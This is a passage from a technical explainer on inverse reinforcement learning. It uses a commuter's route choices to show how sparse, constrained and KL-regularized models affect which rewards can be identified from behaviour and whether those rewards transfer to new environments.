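The limit is lower than the value of any road the commuter uses. For a Tsallis index q above 1, it is τp^(q−1)/(q − 1) below the value of a used road with probability p, and this formula gives the same limit for every used road. The second road has value 0.5 and probability 0.25, so with q = 2 and τ = 1 the limit is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Other sparse regularizers give different limits. If the three road values and τ = 1 stay fixed and each regularizer produces its own policy, the limit on the third road is −0.64 with q = 1.5, −0.11 with the cosine regularizer and −0.73 with the exponential one.

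The observer can infer more from a noisier demonstrator. The table shows what the observer can infer under the q = 2 regularizer at different strengths, with the first road's value again set to 1.

| τ | Policy | Second road's value | Third road's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.5 | at most 0.25 |
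| 2 | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 0.5 | at most −0.25 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | −1 |

The commuter behaves identically at τ = 0 and τ = 0.5, but the observer can infer more at τ = 0.5. A commuter with that much randomness would sometimes take a road only slightly worse than the best, so the absence of such choices implies that every other road is worse by more than a slight margin.

### A conflicting claim

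Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) appear to contradict this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main results concern several demonstrators who share a reward, and assume Shannon entropy. In an appendix, they replace Shannon entropy with any strongly convex, differentiable regularizer and conclude that the condition for identifying the reward stays the same. The claim covers sparsemax because the q = 2 regularizer is strongly convex and differentiable.

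Their argument starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π_E(·|s) = ∇Ω*(Q(s,·)) at τ = 1. Subtracting the state's value v(s) from every action value leaves the policy unchanged. They then treat ∇Ω as the inverse of ∇Ω*, which turns the formula into

∇Ω(π_E)(a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s)

The inversion fails when the policy gives an action zero probability. Sparsemax gives the commuter the same policy whenever the third value is at most 0.25, so ∇Ω* has no inverse there. Applying ∇Ω to that policy returns only one of the many lists of values that lead to it. For an unused action, the equation should be an inequality.

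Even when every probability is positive, the inversion leaves out the terms shared by all actions in a state. These terms matter under regularizers other than Shannon entropy, and using r_E in place of ∇Ω(π_E) includes them.

With that correction, the claim by Rolland and colleagues holds for any differentiable regularizer, provided that the demonstrators use every action in every state, which a steep regularizer ensures. In that case, changing the regularizer changes the known side of the equations for v but not their coefficients, and identification depends only on the coefficients.

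The appendix ends by excluding greedy policies, because they show which action is best but not by how much. But sparsemax can itself produce a greedy policy, as it does for the commuter at τ = 0.5. The exclusion needs to cover any policy that gives some action zero probability.

### Active constraints

A demonstrator may also have to respect a limit, such as a cap on the time spent in a dangerous area. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour model this with a cost Ψ(s,a) for each action and a limit b on the average cost:

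Σ μ(s,a) Ψ(s,a) ≤ b

A constraint is active if the demonstrator is exactly at the limit. The normal cone then also includes every nonnegative multiple of Ψ, so raising each action's reward in proportion to its cost does not change the behaviour. The demonstrator would prefer to take the costly actions more often, but the limit prevents it. If the demonstrator is strictly below the limit, the constraint adds nothing to the cone.

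In their example, the rewards are again 0 and 2, the regularizer is Shannon entropy, and the better action can have a probability of at most 0.75. Without the limit its probability would be 0.88, so the demonstrator chooses (0.25, 0.75). An observer who does not know about the limit would conclude that the gap between the rewards is exactly log 3, about 1.10, but any gap of at least log 3 fits, including the true gap of 2.

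Unused actions give upper limits on rewards, and constraints give lower ones. If a permit limits the softmax commuter to taking the first road on at most half of all mornings, the policy changes from (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) to (0.5, 0.409, 0.091). The rewards of the second and third roads still differ by exactly 1.5. But if the second road's reward is 0.5, the first road's can be anything from 0.70 upwards.

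An active constraint adds only one free number, however many actions it covers, because the rewards of those actions must change in proportion to their costs. Each unused action in a visited state adds its own free number.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, with a strictly convex regularizer, a constrained demonstrator behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with the reward r − ξΨ, for some ξ ≥ 0. In the two-action example, ξ is 0.90, which reduces the gap from 2 to 1.10. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the demonstrator is obeying a rule or likes the action less, though the difference matters if the rule is later lifted.

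Strict convexity is necessary for this equivalence. Suppose there is no regularizer, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the same limit of 0.75 applies. The constrained demonstrator still chooses (0.25, 0.75), but the adjusted reward is zero for both actions. Every policy is optimal for that reward, including those that exceed the limit.

### States the demonstrator never visits

If the commuter never reaches a junction, the observer sees no choices there. With finitely many states and actions and a steep regularizer, the commuter misses a junction only when no sequence of roads leads to it from any possible starting point. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the corresponding result for Shannon entropy over a fixed number of steps, allowing infinitely many states and actions. It shows that two rewards produce the same distribution over paths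 exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the demonstrator encounters with probability zero. If the observer also knew what the demonstrator would do in the unvisited states, potential shaping would be the only remaining ambiguity.

Under sparsemax, a junction can also go unvisited because the commuter avoids every road to it. Suppose the commuter's third road leads to such a junction, B, while the other two lead straight to work, where the drive ends. The limit of 0.25 applies to the third road's action value, which is its reward plus the discounted value of B. With γ = 0.9, if the road's reward is 0, the value of B can be at most 0.28. If the value of B is 10, the road's reward can be at most −8.75. The rewards at B can therefore be anything, provided the road's reward is low enough.

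The theorem needs the subdifferential even when Ω is smooth, because f can still have a kink where a junction gets no visits. Doubling the visits to a junction without changing the choices there doubles its contribution to f, and a function with this property has a kink at zero visits unless it is linear. At the kink, f has many tangent planes, so many different rewards at B fit the behaviour.

### What a sparse model gains and loses

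Unlike Shannon entropy, a sparse regularizer can explain with finite rewards why a demonstrator never takes some actions. But the observer then learns little about how bad those actions are. All the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour predict the same behaviour in the original environment, so this ambiguity matters only if the observer wants to know the reward itself or plans to use it in another environment.

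Assuming Shannon entropy does not solve this problem. If the commuter really follows sparsemax, the third road's exact value does not affect the choices, so any exact estimate of it comes from the assumption, not the data.

Even when a demonstrator does follow Shannon entropy, exact identification is less useful in practice if an action is very bad. A softmax commuter takes a third road with value −10 about once in 96,000 mornings, or more than 260 years of daily driving. With a realistic amount of data, an observer would learn only that the road's value is below some limit, which they could also learn from a sparsemax commuter. Softmax has a larger advantage for moderately bad actions. If the third road has value −1, the softmax commuter takes it on about 8% of mornings, so a few hundred mornings give a fair estimate of its value, whereas the sparsemax commuter at τ = 1 never takes it.

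Knowing the form of the reward can help determine what behaviour alone does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that an observer who knows that the reward belongs to some class can discard every fitting reward outside it. Suppose the three roads take 10, 15 and 30 minutes, and the commuter cares only about time. The observer can infer from the sparsemax policy that 5 extra minutes lower a road's value by 0.5, so each minute lowers it by 0.1. The third road takes 20 minutes longer than the first, so its value is −1, even though the commuter never drives it. The observer can also use the upper limit on the third road's value to test whether only time matters. If the third road took only 16 minutes, its value would be 0.4, and a sparsemax commuter would sometimes take it. If the commuter never did, either something other than time would matter or the regularizer would be wrong.

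## When does a recovered reward hold up in a new environment?

One reason to recover a reward instead of copying a policy is to reuse it when the transition law changes, for example after a change to the road network. Under a steep regularizer, an exactly known policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. The rewards that remain possible all give the same optimal policy in the original environment, but they can give different ones in a new environment because the shaping term depends on the transition law.

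### How shaping becomes harmful

Shaping adds φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)] to the reward, with the expectation taken under the original law P. The observer ends up with a fixed number for each state and action, and those numbers stay the same when the law changes to P′. The added terms then no longer cancel along a path. An agent with the shaped reward behaves as if it had the true reward plus a bonus of

γ ( E_P′[φ(s′)] − E_P[φ(s′)] )

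because the rest of the added term is ordinary shaping under P′. The bonus favours actions that now lead to states with a higher φ than before.

Suppose the commuter's first road has a reward of −0.8 and leads to junction A, from which the rest of the drive is worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the road's action value is −0.8 + 1.8 = 1, as before. The other two roads lead straight to work and are worth 0.5 and −1. Shaping with φ(A) = −2, and zero elsewhere, raises the first road's reward to 1 and reduces the value of the rest of the drive to 0. The softmax commuter behaves identically under both rewards. A diversion then turns the first road into a dead end where the drive stops. The road's true value falls to −0.8, and a commuter with the true reward takes it on 18% of mornings. An agent with the shaped reward still values it at 1 and takes it on 57% of mornings. Under the true regularized objective,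 this agent's policy scores 0.38 lower than the commuter's.

The bonus is zero if φ is constant. For any other φ, an arbitrarily small change in the transition law can alter behaviour. Suppose an action can lead to state x, and a little of that probability moves to a state y with a different φ. Only that action then gets a bonus or penalty, so the policy must change if the regularizer is steep. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that, in general, a reward transfers exactly to all laws near a given one only if it equals the true reward up to a constant.

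Transfer to one particular environment can require less. If the new law shifts the next-state probabilities by the same amounts for every state and action, the bonus is a harmless constant, however large the shift. More generally, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every change it allows is also shaping in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a condition of this kind for two observed demonstrators and a third environment.

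### Restricting the reward class

An observer who knows something about the form of the reward can rule out most shaping. For example, two rewards that depend only on the state can differ by shaping only if, in every state, E[φ(s′)] is the same for all actions. In a road network without chance events, this means φ must be equal at any two junctions that the commuter can reach by a single road from the same place. If these equalities connect all the junctions, φ is constant and one demonstrator is enough. Rolland and colleagues credit the general test, which uses the differences between the actions' transition probabilities, to Cao and colleagues.

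They also cover rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Fewer features make the reward easier to identify, and if no combination of the features gives a constant reward, it may be possible to recover the weights exactly. For a commuter who cares only about travel time, there is just one weight to recover. But the true reward must actually have the assumed form. If the commuter also dislikes bridges, a reward based on time alone will predict the wrong response when a tunnel opens.

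### Two demonstrators and the rank condition

The other remedy is to observe two demonstrators who share a reward but act under different transition laws. Each policy gives the reward up to its own unknown value function:

r = r₁ + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = r₂ + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the closed-form rewards computed from the two policies. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with v₁ and v₂ as the unknowns. Let M₁ be the matrix that turns a function v of the state into v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s′)], and let M₂ be the same for the second demonstrator. Rolland and colleagues prove for Shannon entropy that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

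rank [M₁, M₂] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. There are 2|S| unknowns, and one always remains free because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. In a city with 100 junctions and three roads out of each, there are 300 equations and 200 unknowns, so the rank must be 199. In terms of shaping, the condition means that no change to the reward except a constant counts as shaping under both laws. The condition is equivalent to an earlier one by Cao and colleagues, but easier to check by computer.

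Two demonstrators can even share an environment if they discount the future differently. The test is then the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator.

Rolland and colleagues show that no number of demonstrators is enough to resolve the ambiguity in the reward when the environments have an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A commuter who gets an extra point of reward on every rainy day drives as before, because the choice of road doesn't affect the weather. Any reward that depends only on the weather is a form of shaping in every such environment. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the weather in the new environment either.

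### Passing the test and still failing

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showed that it can be badly misleading when the recovered reward fits the demonstrators only approximately. Their example has two states (0 and 1), two actions, γ = 0.9 and Shannon entropy with τ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. For the first demonstrator, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the action. For the second, this probability is 0.25 + β, with β small, after action 0 in state 0, and 0.25 otherwise.

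Suppose that the observer recovers the true reward with its sign flipped. The first demonstrator's actions have no consequences, so it chooses uniformly under either reward. The second demonstrator can influence the next state only slightly. With β = 0.1, it takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.476 under the true reward and 0.524 under the flipped one. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence takes more than a thousand observed choices in that state. The demonstrator's total loss under the flipped reward is only about 0.013. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state would not help, because both rewards already depend only on the state.

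In the third environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and action 1 moves it to state 1 for good. Under the true reward, an agent in state 0 leaves with probability 0.79 at each step. Under the flipped reward, it stays with probability 0.96. The loss is about 4.81 as a discounted sum, out of a best possible 16.2. (The paper prints a slightly different third law, which would give a loss of about 1.14. This must be a slip, since the law described here reproduces the 4.81.)

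A similar problem arises when the observer has to estimate the transition law. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors. Two environments with the same law could pass the test only because of noise in the estimates.

### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. Treat a reward as a list of numbers, one for each state and action. The changes that count as shaping under a given law then form a flat subspace with as many dimensions as there are states. The subspaces of two laws always have the constant rewards in common, so the first principal angle between them, which is the smallest, is zero. The second principal angle θ₂ is the smallest angle that remains once the constants are set aside:

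cos θ₂ = max ⟨u, w⟩

where u is a shaping change under the first law and w one under the second, both of length one and perpendicular to the constants. The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is above zero. If θ₂ is tiny, some change is shaping for one demonstrator and almost shaping for the other. In the two-state example, θ₂ is about 4 degrees at β = 0.1, and only 36 degrees at the largest possible β, 0.75.

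Suppose that each demonstrator loses at most ε̂ under the recovered reward. By their main theorem, an agent trained on this reward then loses at most

ε = ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

under the true reward, in any environment with the same states and actions. The constant η measures how sharply the regularizer curves as a function of the occupancy measure, and σ measures how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward.

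The proof first shows that if the first demonstrator's loss is small, the recovered reward is close to the true one, up to shaping under the first law. The recovered reward therefore lies in a narrow strip around the true reward, running along the first law's shaping directions. The second demonstrator gives another strip, and the recovered reward must lie where the two overlap. When the strips cross at a small angle, the overlap is a long, thin diamond whose far corners can be a long way from the true reward. This produces the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2), which is 2 at a right angle, about 11 at 36 degrees and about 900 at 4 degrees. Finally, the proof converts the remaining error in the reward into a loss in the new environment.

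A second theorem covers a single demonstrator. The loss in a new environment is at most

(2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max }

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old law and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. So although exact transfer to all nearby laws is impossible without knowing the reward up to a constant, approximate transfer to sufficiently similar ones is not. What has to be similar is the effect of shaping, and two laws that look quite different can agree on that. At β = 0, for example, the two demonstrators' laws in the example have exactly the same shaping changes.

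### Shannon entropy against Tsallis entropy with q = ½

Both theorems require a steep regularizer and a minimum frequency ν_min with which every policy visits every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out the constants for Shannon entropy and for Tsallis entropy with q = ½. They use the normalization k = 1, so their τ is half as strong at this index as the same τ in the formula used here. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, R the largest absolute reward and |A| the number of actions. Apart from a factor of D|S| / (ν_min² τ sin²(θ₂/2)) that both share, the ratio ε/ε̂ is

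- 2H² |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/τ) for Shannon entropy
- 4√2 H⁵ |A|² (2R/τ + 3√|A|)³ for Tsallis entropy with q = ½

The Shannon bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon H, while the Tsallis bound grows only as H⁵. The difference comes from how often the demonstrator takes bad actions, because the frequency of a rarer action gives less information about its value. Action values can differ by an amount proportional to H. Softmax probabilities fall exponentially with that difference, while Tsallis probabilities for q = ½ fall as its inverse square. With three actions, R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum probability of an action is about 10⁻¹⁴ for Shannon entropy and 0.0002 for Tsallis entropy.

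| Discount factor | Shannon factor | Tsallis q = ½ factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.99 | 7 × 10¹³⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that a transferable reward is easier to recover in the Tsallis case. The mechanism is plausible, but they compare two upper bounds without showing that either is tight. The bounds can be extremely loose. In the two-state example with β = 0.1, the loss in the third environment is about 380 times the second demonstrator's loss under the flipped reward, whereas the Shannon bound allows a ratio of about 10²¹. The bounds guarantee transfer if ε̂ is small enough, but they do not predict how well either regularizer would do in practice.

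### The windy grid

Their experiment tests whether a larger angle helps, using only Shannon entropy with τ = 0.3. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a 6 × 6 grid, and with probability β the wind pushes it one step further. One demonstrator faces a north wind and the other an east wind, with β set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The experiment uses ten true rewards, each equal to +1 or −1 on ten randomly chosen state-action pairs and zero elsewhere. Each demonstrator provides a thousand to a million paths of 100 steps.

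They then trained agents on the recovered reward in two new environments. One was a grid with a full-strength south wind. The other was a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a new direction ("right", for instance, moved it down). A stronger wind widened the angle between the demonstrators' laws. As the angle grew, the recovered reward came closer to the true one and the loss fell in both new environments, more so on the grid with changed actions. More demonstrations also brought the reward closer, though many were needed.

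When the angle was small, the recovered reward depended heavily on the random starting point of the search. This is expected because the data barely constrain the reward along the shared shaping directions, so the algorithm should change it little in those directions. The experiment supports using angles to guide the choice of demonstrators, but it can't support the claimed advantage of Tsallis entropy because it did not include Tsallis entropy.

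### Where the proof breaks for sparsemax

The proof's first step, from nearly optimal behaviour to a nearly correct reward, depends on the regularizer being steep. The sparsemax commuter at τ = 1 behaves the same whether the third road is worth −1 or −100. The demonstrator's loss is zero under both rewards, yet the rewards are far apart even after allowing for shaping, so no positive σ exists. The last step still works in a weaker form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for any regularizer, an agent's loss is at most twice the largest difference between its reward and the true one, after the best possible shaping. An observer with nearly the right reward could therefore use it safely, but sparse behaviour may not be enough to find it.

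Suppose the observer gives the third road a value of 0.25, the highest that fits the observed choices, when its true value is −1. Roadworks further on then lower the values of the first two roads by 1.5, to −0.5 and −1. The sparsemax policy now takes the third road on 17% of mornings under the true reward, but on 87.5% under the recovered reward.

A second demonstrator helps only if they take the third road under the new conditions. If neither demonstrator ever takes it, the observer has two upper limits on the road's value and no lower limit, even if the rank condition holds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that, without steepness, similar guarantees will be difficult to obtain unless the observer narrows the reward class or makes further assumptions about which rewards fit.

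### Choosing where to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops a method for choosing the environments in which demonstrators act. The method is for a setting with Shannon entropy regularization of known strength, a fixed number of steps and rewards that are linear in known features. Before each demonstration, the learner picks one environment from a finite set.

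The learner takes the environments in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice. It then picks the environment where demonstrations would add the most information about the reward. To measure this, it calculates how sensitive the optimal policy in each environment is to small changes in the reward, and compares that with the information already collected about the same changes. An environment scores highly if behaviour there depends on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

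After the warm-up, the guaranteed worst-case loss across the set falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the environments jointly reveal, not on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, any direction that matters there but that none of the available environments reveals adds an error that more demonstrations cannot reduce.

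In one experiment, the learner could choose among ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In the "uniform" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the "uneven" sets, some environments were near-duplicates and others were isolated. After 100 demonstrations, the worst losses over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100, were as follows.

| Method | Uniform | Uneven |
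|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped much more in the uneven sets than in the uniform ones, where taking turns was almost as good. The last two rows show the usual case for IRL, in which the reward is learned in one environment. That reward did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator's policy, so recovering a reward is no advantage in itself if too much of the ambiguity remains.

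In a second experiment with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In those mazes the demonstrator moves uniformly at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. The guarantee requires the warm-up, but the learner did better without it in both experiments. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly.

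Extending the method to sparsemax would take more than a new policy formula, because the directions that an environment can reveal would depend on the reward itself. Under Shannon entropy, these directions are the same for every reward, so the learner can compute them before seeing any demonstrations. Under sparsemax, the commuter's choices reveal the third road's value only if it is high enough for the commuter to use that road. The learner would already need a rough idea of that value to know which environment would reveal it.

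## What changes when behaviour is measured against a reference policy?

Most of the regularizers discussed so far treat actions symmetrically, so a commuter who sees no difference between the roads takes each one equally often. Real commuters have habits. A regularizer can represent a habit by penalizing departures from a reference policy π0, which is a fixed distribution over the actions in each state. The usual penalty is the KL divergence:

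Ω(p) = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/π0(a) )

This is zero when p equals π0 and positive otherwise.

### The policy under a KL penalty

The derivative of Ω with respect to p(a) is log(p(a)/π0(a)) + 1. Putting it into the first-order condition and solving for p(a) gives

p(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

Suppose the third road was the best one until a new bridge opened, and the commuter's habit is still π0 = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The values are (1, 0.5, −1) as before, and τ = 1. Multiplying the exponential of each value by its reference probability gives 0.544, 0.330 and 0.221. Dividing by their sum, 1.094, gives the policy (0.497, 0.301, 0.202). The habit raises the third road's probability from 8% under softmax to 20%.

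The value of the state is log 1.094, or 0.090, which is an average action value of 0.446 minus a penalty of 0.356. Following the habit exactly would avoid the penalty but give an average action value of −0.3. Taking the first road every morning would give an action value of 1 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61.

As τ grows, the policy approaches π0 instead of the uniform policy. Above τ ≈ 1.82, the commuter takes the third road most often even though it is the worst, which cannot happen with a symmetric regularizer.

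If π0 is uniform, it multiplies every exponential by the same number, and the policy is softmax again.

Besides habit, π0 can represent someone else's default, such as the route a navigation app suggests. It can also represent a prior belief about which road is best, because the formula has the same form as Bayes's rule, with exp(Q/τ) in place of the likelihood. The policy is the same under all three interpretations.

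A reference policy also helps when a new road is just the other lane of an existing one. Under softmax, adding that lane cut the best road's share from 62% to 45%. With π0 = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the two lanes split one road's reference probability, and the best road keeps its 62%. To choose this π0, the observer has to know that the lanes are duplicates.

In a sequential problem, habits also affect where the commuter goes. A junction with the three roads above is worth 0.090 to this commuter, but it would be worth 0.71 to one whose habit is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because that habit already favours the best road.

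### Habit read as preference

With π0 known, the general closed-form reward becomes

r_E(s,a) = τ log( π_E(a|s)/π0(a|s) )

and the true reward equals this up to potential shaping. For the commuter, the three logarithms are 0.910, 0.410 and −1.090. Each is 0.090 below the true value, so the gaps are correct.

An analyst who wrongly assumes a uniform reference computes τ log π_E instead, which is the same reward plus τ log π0. The commuter's third road then appears to be worth 0.10 when the first is worth 1, because the habit has added log 3, about 1.10, to its true value of −1. The error grows with τ, so at τ = 5 the analyst would value the third road at 4.49 and conclude that it is by far the best.

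The mistake doesn't show in the fit, because the two explanations have the same objective:

r − τ log(π/π0) = (r + τ log π0) − τ log π

The left side describes a commuter with reward r and a habit. The right side describes a commuter with no habit who likes the first commuter's habitual roads for their own sake. The two sides are equal for every policy and every transition law, so watching demonstrators in several environments doesn't help separate reward from habit if they all have the same habit. Even when the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues holds, the analyst recovers r + τ log π0 up to a constant, not r.

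If nothing is known about π0, behaviour does not constrain the reward. A commuter with zero reward everywhere and the habit π0 = π_E would behave exactly as observed, and for any other reward, some π0 would also produce the observed behaviour. For example, if the true values were reversed to (−1, −0.5, 1), a habit of (0.703, 0.259, 0.039) would produce the same choices.

Confusing habit with preference is harmless if the analyst only wants to predict the same commuter, with the same habit and the same τ. It causes trouble when someone gives the inferred reward to a machine that lacks the habit. Suppose roadworks lower the values of the first two roads by 1.5, to −0.5 and −1. A machine that maximizes the misread reward takes the third road, which has a misread reward of 0.10 but a true value of −1, 0.5 less than the first road.

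### Telling habit and preference apart

The simplest remedy is to observe the default directly. On mornings when all roads are equally good, the commuter's choices follow π0. But the observer has to know already that the roads are equally good, which is the kind of fact IRL was meant to discover. A default set by a navigation app is easier to establish because it is recorded separately from the commuter's choices.

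Varying the rewards while π0 stays fixed can also work, but not every variation will do. A toll worth 1 on the first road divides its odds against the third by e, from 2.46 to 0.91, whether the original odds came from habit or preference. The toll reveals τ and nothing about π0. Doubling every reward is more informative. The log odds between two roads are

log( π0(a)/π0(b) ) + (Q(a) − Q(b))/τ

and doubling the rewards of a single choice doubles only the second term. The commuter's odds of the first road against the third then rise from 2.46 to 18.2, a factor of e². The gap in value must therefore be 2τ. Dividing the original odds by e² leaves one third, which is the ratio of the reference probabilities. A commuter without a habit would have gone from 2.46 to its square, 6.07.

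Doubling all the rewards is hard outside a laboratory. An experimenter may find it easier to keep the roads as they are and change the default, for instance by having the app suggest different routes to similar commuters. This assumes that the app's suggestion acts as π0 and that people don't take it as information about traffic.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can help too. In the earlier example, the roads took 10, 15 and 30 minutes and only time mattered. The misread values imply that the first 5 extra minutes reduce the reward by 0.5 and the next 15 by only 0.40. An observer who is sure that every minute counts equally can attribute the discrepancy to habit. If the observer is less sure, the third road could just as well have some other attraction, such as a nice view.

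### Actions outside the support of π0

If π0 gives an action zero probability, perhaps because the commuter has never heard of the road, any use of that action makes the KL divergence infinite. The commuter never takes it, however good it is, so its absence from the data puts no limit on its value. Under sparsemax, an action's absence does put an upper limit on its value.

A tiny reference probability has nearly the same effect. If π0 gives a road a probability of one in a million, the road must be worth almost 14τ more than the alternative before the commuter takes it half the time.

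### Other divergences from π0

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the regularizer is

Ω(p) = Σ π0(a) f( p(a)/π0(a) )

Write u for the ratio p(a)/π0(a). The derivative of Ω with respect to p(a) is f′(u), so for any two actions with positive probability

Q(a) − Q(b) = τ ( f′(u(a)) − f′(u(b)) )

The observer can still infer differences in value between actions from the policy, but must now compare each action's probability with its probability under the reference policy π0. If π0 gives every action positive probability, the regularizer is steep exactly when f′(u) tends to minus infinity as u approaches zero. When the regularizer is steep, the policy determines the reward up to shaping, for the reasons given earlier.

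*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls KL(π‖π0), the divergence used above, the reverse KL, while Brekelmans and colleagues call it the forward KL. Writing out the arguments avoids this ambiguity. KL(π0‖π) is the average of log(π0/π) under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence here uses f(u) = ½(u − 1)², though some papers omit the ½. The mixed divergence is the sum of this chi-squared divergence and KL(π‖π0). The policies for the commuter with π0 = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) are as follows.

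| Divergence | f′(u) | Steep | Policy at τ = 1 | Policy at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π0) | log u + 1 | yes | (0.497, 0.301, 0.202) | (0.703, 0.259, 0.039) |
| KL(π0‖π) | −1/u | yes | (0.522, 0.226, 0.252) | (0.704, 0.156, 0.140) |
| Chi-squared | u − 1 | no | (0.46, 0.36, 0.18) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| Mixed | u + log u | yes | (0.337, 0.276, 0.387) | (0.469, 0.336, 0.195) |

At τ = 0.5, the chi-squared commuter never takes the road that is more likely under the habit, so the observer can infer that this road is worth at most −0.5 if the first road is worth 1. The mixed commuter stays closest to the habit because both penalties apply.

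When the reference policy is uniform, these divergences reduce to regularizers discussed earlier. Chi-squared at strength τ becomes sparsemax at strength nτ, and KL(π0‖π) becomes the logarithmic regularizer at strength τ/n. The family that Wang and colleagues call α-divergences, with α between 0 and 1, becomes the Tsallis regularizer with q = 1 − α. Brekelmans and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which α = q.

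The divergences differ most for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose a commuter chooses between two roads, and the reference policy takes one of them with probability 0.001. If that rare road is better by 10τ, the commuter takes it on 96% of mornings under KL(π‖π0), 90% under KL(π0‖π) and 1.1% under chi-squared. An observer who sees the commuter take the rare road half the time would infer that it is better by 6.9τ, 2.0τ or 500τ respectively.

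A wrong reference policy also causes larger errors under regularizers other than KL(π‖π0). Under KL(π‖π0), an analyst who wrongly assumes a uniform reference still estimates the reward gap between the first two roads correctly, because those roads have equal reference probabilities. Under chi-squared at τ = 1, the analyst estimates this gap as 0.3 instead of 0.5. Under KL(π0‖π), the estimate is 0.83, and the third road appears better than the second.

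The conclusion about actions outside the support of π0 also depends on the divergence. Under KL(π0‖π), an action with zero reference probability adds nothing to the penalty, so the commuter will use it if it is good enough. If the commuter never uses it, we can therefore infer an upper limit on its value.

### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a reference distribution over whole paths. They start from P₀, the distribution of paths that a baseline policy produces in the environment. Among all path distributions whose average feature counts are close enough to the demonstrator's, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from P₀. The result has the same form as the policy above:

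P(path) ∝ P₀(path) exp( Σ θᵢ fᵢ(path) )

where fᵢ(path) is the discounted count of feature i along the path and θᵢ is its reward weight. How closely the counts have to match depends on the number of demonstrations, and this tolerance becomes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

Working with paths allows the feature weights θᵢ to be learned without a transition model. The learner can sample paths with any policy, then weight each path by exp(Σ θᵢ fᵢ) and by the probability of its actions under the baseline divided by their probability under the sampling policy. The transition probabilities appear in both path distributions and cancel. The learner then raises θᵢ for each feature that appears more often in the demonstrations than in the reweighted sample by more than the tolerance.

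The sampling policy affects only how noisy this estimate is, whereas the baseline determines which reward the method recovers. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the baseline as uninformed and effectively uniform over paths. The method is then close to maximum entropy IRL. An informative baseline could separate the demonstrator's habit from the reward, provided that it matches that habit.

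When actions have deterministic outcomes, an agent would produce this path distribution by maximizing the undiscounted sum, over the states it visits, of reward minus the KL divergence from the baseline policy. When outcomes are random, the method has the same flaw as the 2008 maximum entropy model, because the exponential also changes the probabilities of chance events. Suppose the bridge is closed on one morning in ten, and driving towards it has a reward of 1 if it is open and −1 if it is closed. Among paths towards the bridge, P gives only 1.5% of the probability to those where it is closed, as if the commuter could influence the closures.

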